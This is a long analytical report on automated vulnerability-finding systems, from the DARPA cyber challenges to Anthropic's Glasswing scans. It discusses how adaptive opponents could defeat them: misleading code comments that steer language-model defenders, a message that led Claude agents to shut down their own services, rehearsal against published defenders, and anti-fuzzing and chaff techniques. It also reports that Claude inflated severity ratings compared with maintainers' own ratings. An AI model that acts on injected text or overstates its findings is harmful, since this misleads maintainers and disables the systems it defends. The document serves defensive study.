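Most of the systems' money probably went on searching for flaws. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests, where the agents received a working PoV for each flaw, running Claude Code on all 63 planted flaws cost $120 in model time, or less than $4 per correct fix. MultiRetrieval cost $222, or about $7 per correct fix. Plain fuzzing was also cheap when the researchers knew where to look. Three runs found 34 flaws in a total of 8,906 processor-hours, which would cost about $600, or $18 per flaw, at the roughly seven cents per core-hour implied by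 Atlantis's budget. But these runs covered only harnesses known to reach a planted flaw and stopped once they had found every flaw there, whereas a contest system also had to pay for searches that found nothing.

Checking the patches cost much more than writing them. Experts spent one person-week reviewing each laboratory agent's output, which would cost far more than $222 at any normal salary. Writing a patch has remained cheap with newer models. With a limit of $5 per flaw, less than the cost of an hour of an engineer's review, Codex passed every check on 59% of Shen and colleagues' difficult cases.

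## What could a human or adaptive opponent still exploit?

An adaptive opponent could look for flaws that the contests did not reward, hide flaws from the machines' tools, mislead their language models, or break in without using a software flaw. In 2016 the only live attackers were other machines built to the same rules, and in 2025 nobody attacked the defenders. Experiments outside the contests have demonstrated some of these weaknesses. Others are inferences from how the systems work, and no one has published a test of them on a finalist.

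### The opponents in the two finals

The 2016 teams planned for hostile rivals. Shellphish, for example, hid a back door in its patches, and another team's exploits trapped a rival's program in an endless loop. But people could not change a machine once the final had begun, so a machine could respond to a tactic only if its makers had anticipated it. The rules also recognized only two kinds of successful exploit.

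In 2025, DARPA could disqualify a team for most of the hostile tactics it might have tried. The rules counted a patch as malicious if it added new functions or tried to earn points without fixing a flaw, so a back door like Shellphish's could have gotten a team disqualified. Teams also could not use a competitor's resources, exploit loopholes in the scoring or connect to anything outside the approved network. DARPA encouraged teams to contact the organizers if they suspected interference from a rival or an outsider, so the systems had little need for their own defenses.

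Some rules also took away options that a real defender has. A patch could not contain damage by moving risky code into a separate process, though web browsers use a similar method to protect their users. The systems also could not compare a challenge with the public version of the project, as a maintainer who suspects tampering can, because that would have exposed the planted flaws.

These rules suited a test of finding and fixing flaws, but they mean the final provides no evidence of how the systems would cope with an attack. Zhang and colleagues suggest that systems in future contests could attack one another's patches.

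### When it pays to attack, patch or wait

In the 2016 contest, rivals could learn from every patch and attack a team used, because they could download the patches and record the attacks. In *How Shall We Play a Game?*, Bao, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2017) modeled this problem mathematically. The group included Brumley, whose company made Mayhem, and members of Shellphish.

In the model, two players run the same flawed software. In each round, a player who knows about the flaw can attack, publish a patch or keep the flaw secret. Neither knows whether the other has found it, and one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player has five characteristics:

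- the chance *p* of finding the flaw in a given round
- the chance *q* of detecting an attack and reusing the exploit
- the number of rounds it needs to turn a published patch into an exploit
- the speed at which it patches its own machines
- the value *u* of attacking successfully for one round

Suppose player 1 knows the flaw and believes there is a chance *b* that player 2 knows it too. If player 1 waits, that chance becomes 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*) in the next round, where *p* is player 2's chance of finding the flaw. If player 1 attacks and sees no sign that player 2 has noticed, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), where *q* is player 2's chance of learning the flaw from the attack.

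In one example, player 2 has *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.9. Starting from *b* = 0, it has a 50% chance of knowing the flaw one round later if player 1 waits, and 95% if player 1 attacks. A round of attack is worth 1 point to player 1 and 20 points to player 2, which has fewer machines at risk. By attacking, player 1 gains 1 point but adds 0.45 × 20 = 9 points to its expected loss in the next round, assuming player 2 uses whatever it learns.

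Player 1 does better by publishing a patch. It can patch its own machines much faster than player 2 can, so its best strategy is to protect itself for two rounds, then attack the machines player 2 has not yet patched.

The best move changes with the players' abilities:

| Situation | Best move |
|---|---|
| Neither player can reuse a captured exploit | Attack as soon as you find the flaw |
| The opponent reuses exploits well but patches slowly | Publish a patch, wait until your own machines are safe, then attack |
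| The opponent reuses exploits well and patches quickly | Publish a patch and do not attack |
| The opponent has published a patch | Attack as soon as you have an exploit |

A player who keeps a flaw secret earns nothing from it that round. Waiting could still make sense if an attack will be worth more later, but the other player may find the flaw in the meantime.

The third row contradicts the older cyber-hawk model, in which at least one player should always attack. That model gave each player only one move, so no player had to worry about retaliation. Bao and colleagues likewise find that players are more aggressive in shorter games. Some of their formulas for patching speed imply a negative share of machines and are clearly misprinted, so the general pattern is more trustworthy than the exact thresholds.

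They also replayed the 2016 final with a more strategic version of Mechanical Phish. They estimated the players' abilities from the first 15 rounds and used the model to choose Mechanical Phish's moves after that. Its score rose from 254,452 to 268,543, enough for second place and an extra $250,000. In a separate replay of the last rounds, the strategic version withdrew some patches after measuring how much they lowered its score. Much of the gain may therefore have come from avoiding such patches rather than from outwitting rivals. Shellphish calculated that a simple rule, patching a program only after attacking it, would have scored even higher, at 271,506.

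Both calculations hold the rivals' moves fixed, so they cannot show how either strategy would do against rivals who responded to it. The model also assumes the players know each other's abilities. Bao and colleagues point out that a player could appear weak by never attacking, but they leave deception to future work.

The last row of the table matters most for open-source software, where anyone can read a patch as soon as the maintainers publish it. An attacker who has built an exploit from the patch has no reason to delay using it, because the vulnerability is already public. A system that writes patches in minutes therefore also helps attackers if users take weeks to install them.

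### Flaws that could not earn points

DARPA defined a vulnerability as a flaw that allowed a crash reachable through a harness, and accepted only flaws in C or Java code. Under these rules, the final did not test other flaws, and it is unknown whether the systems could find them.

The definition was broader than it sounds. According to Zhang and colleagues, the planted flaws covered 34 types of weakness, including some that let an attacker run system commands or reach files outside a permitted folder. Those last flaws would not normally crash a program, but a sanitizer can stop the program when it does something forbidden. One planted flaw in Apache POI let a spreadsheet make the program contact an address the attacker chose. Plain fuzzing misses this flaw, but at least one contest system found it.

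A general-purpose sanitizer needs a rule that holds for nearly every program, and many permission and design errors break no such rule. For example, a hospital website might let any logged-in patient open another patient's record. The program finds the right record and displays it without error. This behavior is a serious flaw only because of who is reading the record, and the code may not state who is allowed to read it.

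An opponent could also exploit insecure settings. In the AI Cyber Challenge's delta scans, a change of settings counted only if it exposed a crash, so finding an unchanged default password or a database left open to the internet would have earned no points.

The best reply is that language models can read documentation. A model could work out from a manual that patients should see only their own records, then write a check that stops the program when someone breaks this rule. Existing tools could then search for inputs that trigger the check. This seems feasible, though the contest gave teams no reason to try it. However, a model that misunderstood the manual would write the wrong check, and the system would have no independent test to reveal the mistake.

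An opponent could also look for vulnerabilities in code that no harness reaches. The finalists' tools depended on harnesses that the projects or the organizers had already written, and most open-source projects' harnesses are public. The five challenges without harnesses included the kernel of FreeRTOS, an operating system for small devices, and lwIP, a networking library. DARPA treated these challenges as unscored research and set aside no separate budget for them. Zhang and colleagues list automatic harness writing among the abilities future contests could test.

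### Programs built to mislead or exhaust the tools

Ordinary projects accidentally overwhelmed some of the finalists. Wireshark probably filled two systems' disks, and one easily triggered timeout in PDFBox kept fuzzers from reaching the flaws behind it. Someone who designed a program to exhaust a cyber reasoning system (CRS) could probably do so more reliably.

Programmers have built such obstacles on purpose, mostly to protect software from attackers. The developer keeps a clean copy for testing and releases one that is hard to fuzz. Of three techniques published in 2019, one makes the program run far more slowly under a fuzzer than for ordinary users. Another corrupts the record of which code an input has reached, so the fuzzer cannot identify which inputs are worth keeping. The third interferes with symbolic execution and with tools that track how a program uses its input. With these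 techniques applied to real programs, popular fuzzers found 70.3% fewer paths and 93.0% fewer crashes.

Those figures come from compiled programs, so they are more relevant to 2016 than to 2025. The 2016 machines had only binaries, whereas a system with the source code can remove an obstacle it recognizes and rebuild the program. A language model can also look for flaws without running the program, so a delay does not slow it down. Both methods could plausibly work, but the final did not test either.

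*Chaff Bugs* (Hu, Hu and Dolan-Gavitt, 2018) takes the opposite approach and gives attackers too much to find. It adds large numbers of harmless bugs to a program, much as military aircraft drop strips of foil, called chaff, to confuse radar. Only a particular value in the input triggers each bug, so ordinary users should never encounter it. Once triggered, the bug either overwrites a variable that the program does not use or writes only values that cannot give an attacker control, so at worst the program crashes.

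"Chaff Bugs: Deterring Attackers by Making Software Buggier" describes adding thousands of harmless bugs to real software, including the web server nginx and the audio library libFLAC, without impairing its normal functions. Existing tools for assessing crashes rated these bugs as exploitable. If a program had one dangerous bug among 1,000 harmless ones, an attacker who investigated them in random order would have to check about 500 on average to find it.

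The method works only if attackers cannot see the source code, and only for programs that can crash on a malicious input without affecting other users. Nginx qualifies because it restarts any of its processes that fail. Hu and colleagues did not try to make the bugs look natural, and an attacker who learned to recognize them could ignore them all.

Chaff bugs, which are planted deliberately and can't be exploited, could have wasted a rival's time in the 2016 final, because a crash alone earned nothing. In the 2025 final a crash was enough to score, so a harmless bug could have earned as many points as a dangerous one. A system built to that standard could keep software maintainers busy with flaws that no attacker can use.

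Automation makes this kind of distraction less effective. RoboDuck's agent could examine a suspected flaw for about 50 cents, so 500 investigations would cost about $250. But the agent was checking whether a flaw was real, and determining whether an attacker could use it is often harder and would probably cost more.

Deception can also help defenders when the attacker is an AI system. In 2026 a team from the security company Horizon3.ai tested whether AI models fall for decoys such as a fake file of passwords (hrbrmstr, *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, 2026). The 21 models fell for them 78.5% of the time, compared with about 37% for human testers. When a model had recognized a trap in its written reasoning, it still attacked in about 73% of cases.

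Attackers may find it easy to narrow the gap between recognizing a trap and avoiding it. An attacker who knew about the result could add a separate check that stops the model whenever its reasoning mentions a trap. The figures are therefore good evidence that decoys work on unprepared AI attackers, but weaker evidence that they will keep working.

### Text that misleads a language model

A language model uses comments and function names as evidence of what code does, although a compiler ignores comments and doesn't check whether names are accurate. Someone who contributes code to a project can therefore try to influence the model's judgment with misleading comments and names, without changing how the program behaves.

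Researchers have added text to compiled programs that left the programs' behavior unchanged but caused a language model to misinterpret the code. They showed this in a few short examples, which is limited evidence of how often the method would work on a large project, and they did not target any of the 2025 finalists.

The closest thing to a test of this in the 2025 final was a set of 13 static-analysis reports, five of them false. BugBuster classified ten correctly and Artiphishell nine, according to Zhang and colleagues. Labeling every report true would have given eight correct answers. Both systems relied mainly on a language model to classify the reports.

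Systems that required stronger evidence made fewer mistakes but gave fewer answers. Buttercup answered only one report and FuzzingBrain seven, all correctly. Atlantis answered eight and got two wrong because it matched false reports to real crashes. These numbers are small, and the reports were not written by an opponent who had studied the systems. Even so, the results suggest that language models judged false claims poorly when they had no test to run.

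Misleading text also caused patches to fail by accident. The networking library Mongoose combines its source files into one large file before compiling it. Markers in the large file make crash reports refer to the original, smaller files. In Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests, the patching agents followed the reports and changed the smaller files instead of the large one that gets compiled. This affected three planted flaws. Contest systems correctly fixed at least two of the three, so current methods can overcome the problem.

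In a more hostile example, from the 2026 collegiate defense competition, attackers sent a misleading message that led Claude agents to temporarily shut down their own services. Those agents were running a network rather than repairing code, but the incident shows that an opponent can use text to make a defender disable the services it is protecting.

The strongest defense in the 2025 designs is that they test suspected flaws by running the program. A false comment in the code may mislead a model into reporting a flaw, but it can't make a harmless input crash the program, so testing catches most false alarms. Testing gives much less protection against missed flaws, because a system never tests the suspected flaws it discards. RoboDuck, for example, used a model to score thousands of suspected flaws and examined at most the top fifth. Text that made a real flaw look safe could keep it out of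 that group. This is an inference from the design, since nobody has published a test of this attack on RoboDuck.

Fuzzers provide a second line of defense because misleading comments don't affect them. Plain fuzzing can find 34 of the 63 planted flaws regardless of the surrounding text. But the systems depended most on language models for the other 29, so an opponent would do best to combine misleading text with a flaw that is hard to find by fuzzing.

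Patches are vulnerable in a similar way. Tests can show that a patch stops a crash. Three of the systems also used a model to assess whether at least some patches fixed the underlying flaw. If the same model writes and reviews a patch, a misleading comment might cause it to write a weak patch and then approve it. Using a different model for the review might reduce this risk, although two models can share a weakness.

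### Rehearsing against a published defender

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, so an attacker can run a copy as often as their budget allows and learn what it misses. This weakness is a straightforward inference, as there appears to be no published experiment in which an attacker practiced against one of these systems.

Suppose that in each run, a system has an 80% chance of finding any given easy flaw and a 10% chance of finding any given hard one, and that half of all flaws are easy. Against flaws chosen at random, it succeeds 45% of the time. An attacker could run the same system five times on each candidate flaw and keep only one that escapes every run. An easy flaw would escape about once in 3,000 attempts, while a hard one would escape 59% of the time. The attacker would almost always end up with a hard flaw, which the defender would have about a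 10% chance of finding in a single run.

A detection rate measured on flaws that nobody chose with the system in mind can therefore be far too optimistic against an opponent who rehearses. The planted flaws in the 2025 final were of this kind, because their designers wanted to vary the challenges and could not know exactly what each finalist would miss. At the final's average of roughly $1,000 per system for each challenge, five rehearsals would cost about $5,000, which is a lot for a casual attacker but very little for a government.

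An attacker could also rehearse against patches. Iranmanesh and colleagues found that an AI agent that can see a patched program often gets around the patch. Before the defender has found the flaw, an attacker with a copy of the defender's system could study the sort of patch it tends to write.

Defenders can run more than one system. In the final, the seven systems together found far more of the planted flaws than Atlantis did alone, so one system may find a flaw that another misses. An attacker would then have to rehearse against all of them. Defenders can also change the published version by using a newer model, adding private tests or running the search for longer. Each change makes the attacker's rehearsals less reliable, though a flaw that is hard for one version to find will often be hard for the next.

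Publication also helps defenders, because maintainers can run the same tools on their own code and fix what they find before an attacker uses it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that others could adapt the systems to write exploits, but argue that the systems still favor defense because they also repair flaws. Whether they do depends on who runs them first and how quickly the repairs reach users, and an attacker does not need a patch, an accurate verdict on a report or the maintainers' approval.

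Keeping the defender secret would offer only partial protection. An outsider without a copy can still learn something about the defender's methods by submitting code to a project and seeing which changes it rejects. This would be slower than testing attacks on a private copy, and a long series of rejected submissions might attract attention.

### Attacks that need no software flaw

A CRS examines code, so it has nothing to patch when an attacker logs in with a stolen password, an employee misuses legitimate access, or a caller persuades staff to reset an account. In each case, the program works as its developers intended. The task in both contests was limited to code, so neither covered these attacks, and neither final produced data on how much of the remaining risk they account for.

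The systems were built to find and fix software flaws, so it would be unfair to fault them for not stopping attackers who use stolen passwords. Other defenses address that threat, such as requiring a second proof of identity. But if automated patching made software flaws scarce, adaptive opponents would probably put more effort into stealing passwords and deceiving people. Successful attacks could then fall less sharply than software flaws.

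An opponent could also attack the CRS itself, which compiles and runs unfamiliar code, holds keys to paid services and proposes changes to software that other people will use. In the 2025 final, the approved network limited what a compromised CRS could have reached. An organization that connected one to its own code and servers would have to provide that isolation itself.

The US Army has raised this concern about a broader kind of defender, agents that would read data from its network sensors and respond to intruders automatically. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes Project Griffin, a pilot program for these agents. Wayne Sok, a product manager for the Army's cyber defenses, warned that "if the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed."

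The Army's request to suppliers includes several safeguards. Administrators must be able to set how confident an agent has to be before it takes a given level of action. The system must keep a complete record of its actions. People must also have a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds and a way to undo commands the agents have already given.

These controls would limit the damage from a misled agent if someone noticed in time. They are less useful against an opponent who persuades an agent to do nothing, because there is no action to stop or reverse. The same problem arises when a patching system wrongly dismisses a flaw.

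## Do the results hold for software in everyday use?

Since the 2025 final, the finalists' systems have found flaws in Android, Linux and other widely used software, and maintainers have fixed many of them. The systems therefore work outside the contest, but the share of flaws they catch is unknown because nobody knows how many flaws such software contains. General-purpose language models now flag suspected flaws much faster than people can check and repair them.

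### What became of the 2016 machines

ForAllSecure turned Mayhem into a commercial product for testing software. Shellphish published Mechanical Phish's code, and researchers kept using the contest's test programs, including in the 2017 experiment with untrained workers. Some contestants also kept working in the field, including Tyler Nighswander of Theori, who told DARPA's podcast that he had been on the team that won in 2016.

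### The trial after the 2025 final

DARPA set aside $1.4 million for the seven finalists to use their systems on important software. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said it would pay in steps of $10,000, up to $200,000 per team. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agency reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they worked with the software's maintainers. By the time the trial ended in March 2026, the teams had made 83 finds across more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data-storage tool Redis. DARPA awarded $830,000.

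That is exactly $10,000 per flaw. Cybersecurity Dive describes $10,000 as the most a team could earn per project, but the round figure suggests DARPA paid by the flaw. DARPA does not appear to have published how many of the 83 flaws the maintainers confirmed or fixed, or how many hours people spent on them.

The teams' own counts supply some of the missing figures. By February 2026, FuzzingBrain had counted 62 flaws in 26 projects. Maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36. Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, according to Woeste, and maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed eight more. For the two teams together, maintainers had confirmed 69% of the flaws and fixed 52%. The team 42-b3yond-6ug found another 22, including 12 in the Linux kernel and related components, but Woeste doesn't say how many have been fixed. The three counts total 109, so they probably include flaws outside DARPA's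 83.

FuzzingBrain's team had to do more than the final required. It used a language model to write new harnesses, then ran fuzzers on each target, typically for 20 hours or more. A badly written harness can crash a program by calling it in a way that no real user could, so the team checked that each harness worked properly, called the code correctly, started from the right entry point and did not bypass a security boundary. The team reports a false-positive rate below 5%, but the true rate could be higher because maintainers had not yet confirmed 19 of the 62 reports.

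The team rated 22 of the flaws it found as critical or high in severity. One of them was in simdutf, a text-conversion library that Node.js and many other projects use. Others mattered less, such as two of the six in the printing system CUPS, which, judging by the function names, were in its fuzzing code and not in the part that prints. The list also includes a flaw in how curl reused connections, which could bypass a login check. That kind of flaw doesn't necessarily cause a crash, so it might have scored no points in the final.

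### Making the systems usable by others

All seven finalists published their code, but more than half a year later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that the systems were largely unusable outside their original teams. The teams had built them for the contest's cloud, which no longer exists. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and over 40 terabytes of storage. Each team had also written its own software for tracking model spending and testing patches, so nobody could easily combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher.

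"Largely unusable" is a little harsh, because the group's own survey lists standalone versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain. Trail of Bits also offers a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

The group's remedy, OSS-CRS, runs these systems on a single machine. The user supplies a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and sets limits on processors, memory and model spending. Several systems can run side by side and exchange inputs, proofs of vulnerability (PoVs) and patches through shared folders. Adapting each of Atlantis's three bug-finders took between one and just over four working days. The group left out symbolic execution, which had caused compatibility problems and produced only 1.7% of Atlantis's results in the contest.

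The group then ran the adapted Atlantis on eight projects, the largest with nearly two million lines of code. Each run had 16 processor cores, 24 hours and $50 for language models. Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity. When the group wrote its paper, maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one more, and not yet responded about the other six.

If each project had one run, the models cost at most $400. At the seven cents per core-hour implied by Atlantis's budget in the final, computing adds about $215, bringing the total to roughly $60 per bug. Atlantis cost about $2,400 for each flaw it proved in the final, but the comparison is unfair to that run because its budget also covered patches and it had to meet deadlines. A small project could afford the computing, though the $60 excludes the labor of the people who reviewed every patch by hand and reported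 each bug through the project's preferred channel.

Several of the group's members also worked on Atlantis and so have an interest in its success, but three fixes by outside maintainers are hard to dismiss. OSS-CRS's main technical limit is that it still needs at least one harness per project. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body within the Linux Foundation, now hosts both OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain.

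### The slow part is human

After a system reports a flaw, someone has to decide whether it is real, whether an attacker can reach it, whether somebody has already reported it, and whether it violates a guarantee the maintainers actually make. Maintainers then have to write or review a fix and release it, and users have to install it, which can take weeks.

Maintainers were short of time before the finalists began sending reports. Chin and colleagues note that curl closed its reward program after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. Maintainers of the video software FFmpeg criticized Google for reporting valid bugs without patches. A cyber reasoning system (CRS) can address both problems by supplying a proof of the bug and a correct patch, but many AI patches that pass automatic tests are wrong.

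The largest test of this human capacity is Project Glasswing. Anthropic launched it in April 2026 to give selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. As of November 2, according to Anthropic (2026), its models had found 37,966 suspected flaws in these projects. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers, 3,225 of them without outside review, and maintainers had patched 629.

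Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, cites a much lower count of fixes by Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Garrity counted 217 flaws marked fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers. Both fix counts come from Anthropic. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 counts every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied.

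The two counts of fixes differ in trend as well as in total. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) stresses that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between September and November. But the broader count rose by 208 in the same two months, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so fixing was slow but had not stalled. Outsiders can't yet check most of the broader count, because Anthropic keeps a flaw's details secret until its disclosure period ends.

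The table compares Anthropic's results with those of smaller efforts. KIberschutz is Cornelißen's own AI-assisted search for flaws.

| Effort | Flaws | Projects | Confirmed by maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FuzzingBrain, February 2026 | 62 | 26 | 43 | 36 (58%) |
| Team Atlanta with OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 | 17 | 9 (36%) |
| KIberschutz | 120 | 15 | Not given | About 96 (80%) |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | 5,087 | 680 | Not given; 3,635 acknowledged | 629 (12%) |

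Anthropic's rate is low partly because more than half of its reports were less than two months old. But maintainers already had about 2,300 reports in early September, and even if all 629 fixes were for those, nearly three-quarters would still have had no known fix two months later. In May, eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reported that serious bugs took an average of two weeks to fix, presumably counting only those that were fixed. By then, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

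Cornelißen credits his higher rate to checking each finding and attaching a proof before any maintainer sees it. He has an interest in that explanation, but FuzzingBrain's results are also consistent with it. However, checking takes time, and Anthropic calls human review "the rate limiting step". In the two months to November, its models added nearly 12,000 suspected flaws, almost twice as many as the outside firms had reviewed since the start.

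Anthropic responded in October with a service called OSS Scanner. Projects that sign up receive reports immediately, without human review. This shortens Anthropic's queue because the maintainers check the reports instead. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service only for projects that already keep up with their verified reports.

The reports sent to curl suggest how much checking that can involve. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 from Anthropic. Of the 34 covered by VulnCheck's count, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were of low severity and nine still awaited a decision, so 76% of the decided cases were rejected. That rate isn't directly comparable with the 94.2% valid rate, which covers only findings that the outside firms reviewed and includes real bugs that maintainers don't consider worth fixing. Curl is also one of the most heavily examined programs in the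 world, so its remaining flaws are unusually hard to find.

Exaggerated severity ratings add to maintainers' work, because maintainers look at serious reports first. Of the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Since October 26, curl has accepted reports of low or medium severity only as public issues. Cornelißen attributes this change to an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

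Woeste suggests that a CRS could check its findings against a project's documentation before reporting them. This check would have ruled out the Apache POI exceptions from the 2025 final. Developers are already building model-based tools for this. These tools could save a lot of time, but a model that misread the documentation might discard a real flaw before anyone saw it.

Operators of critical infrastructure have been even slower to adopt the finalists' tools. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some operators did not understand how the systems would fit their equipment, some thought their own staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, in a partnership with the US Department of Health and Human Services. It had to build an entirely new system for the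 devices because their software usually comes as binaries, which language models read less well than source code.

### Have general-purpose models overtaken the contest systems?

The results probably hold for everyday software in the range of flaws the systems find. The flaws on Anthropic's list include forged certificates in the encryption library wolfSSL and a way to become administrator of the chat program Rocket.Chat without logging in. In October, Ticong (2026) reported in *Claude Finds 493 Security Issues in Open-Source Code* on a search of 25 projects that found protections that had silently stopped working. Like the curl login flaw, many of these flaws need not cause a crash, which the 2025 final required.

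Anthropic has also reported far more flaws than the 83 from DARPA's trial. This is weak evidence about whether a model alone beats a purpose-built system, because the amount of effort differed so much. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in model credits.

The research group Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. For exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of three to 13 months. Mythos Preview's successor, Mythos 5, was only modestly better.

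The evidence on finding flaws was mixed. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious published vulnerabilities was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. A better model could explain the jump, but so could a large increase in spending on searches that earlier models could also have done. The company AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos Preview reported five flaws in curl, which several AI scanners had already checked, but only one was confirmed as a vulnerability, and its severity was low. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain was probably more in fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. Its evidence predates the complaints about inflated ratings.

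The CyberGym benchmark gives a model a description of each flaw and asks for an input that triggers it, which the contests call a PoV. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models' scores on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. This appears to be a much clearer improvement, but writing a PoV is only part of finding an unknown flaw.

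General-purpose agents were somewhat better than the contest's top systems at repairing the difficult flaws in Shen and colleagues' study. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) compared four kinds of design on flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge. General-purpose coding agents repaired a wider range of flaws, while agents built for patching were more efficient, and no design was always best.

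No published test appears to compare a finalist's system with a general-purpose agent on the same code, using the same model and budget. Such a test would be valuable because the finalists' systems already run on general-purpose models and can switch to newer ones. Comparing the 2025 version of Atlantis with a 2026 model mostly measures a year of progress in models.

The tools around a model still make a large difference. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had agents search 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens (the units of text that models process). Agents that coordinated and shared information found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about a third as many tokens per flaw.

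XBOW, a company that uses AI to test software, found that interacting with a live website helped models more than reading its source code did. GPT-5.5 without the source code outperformed the older GPT-5 with it. This fits the 2025 final, where running the program on an input was the best protection against a model's mistakes. Epoch AI attributes Mythos Preview's low false-alarm rate partly to its skill at building exploits, which prove that a flaw is real.

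A CRS combines this kind of testing with fuzzers, removal of duplicates and a spending limit. An engineer could give a general-purpose agent the same tools, which would remove most of the difference between the two. Early users of Mythos and GPT-5.5 still needed people to direct the models and check their results, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

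The finalists argue that their systems are cheaper. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits told Cybersecurity Dive that a company could spend $50,000 to $75,000 on Claude without realizing it and get only minor bugs. Brunson has a rival tool to promote, but the OSS-CRS runs, with their $50 limit, show that a spending cap is practical and that a system can still find real bugs under one.

### The same ability in attackers' hands

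Attackers can use any of these tools. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, found significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. XBOW considered Mythos Preview better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which seems to contradict Epoch AI. The two may have tested different things, since XBOW focuses on websites and several of Epoch AI's benchmarks concern browsers and operating systems.

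Restricting the strongest models gives only limited protection. XBOW's tests in August 2026 showed that cheaper models, some of them free to download, could handle moderately complex hacking tasks that such models had failed six months earlier. A user can run a cheap model many times for the price of one run of a leading model, and sometimes get a better result.

VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and had so far learned of attacks on only two. That is mildly reassuring, but the count would miss any flaws that an attacker found first and kept secret.

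Anthropic's unreviewed backlog of more than 31,000 suspected flaws is a concern for the same reason. By September, maintainers had patched at least 18 of its findings before Anthropic reported them, so other people find the same flaws independently. An attacker who finds one can confirm it with a working exploit and use it immediately, while the defender's report is still waiting for review.
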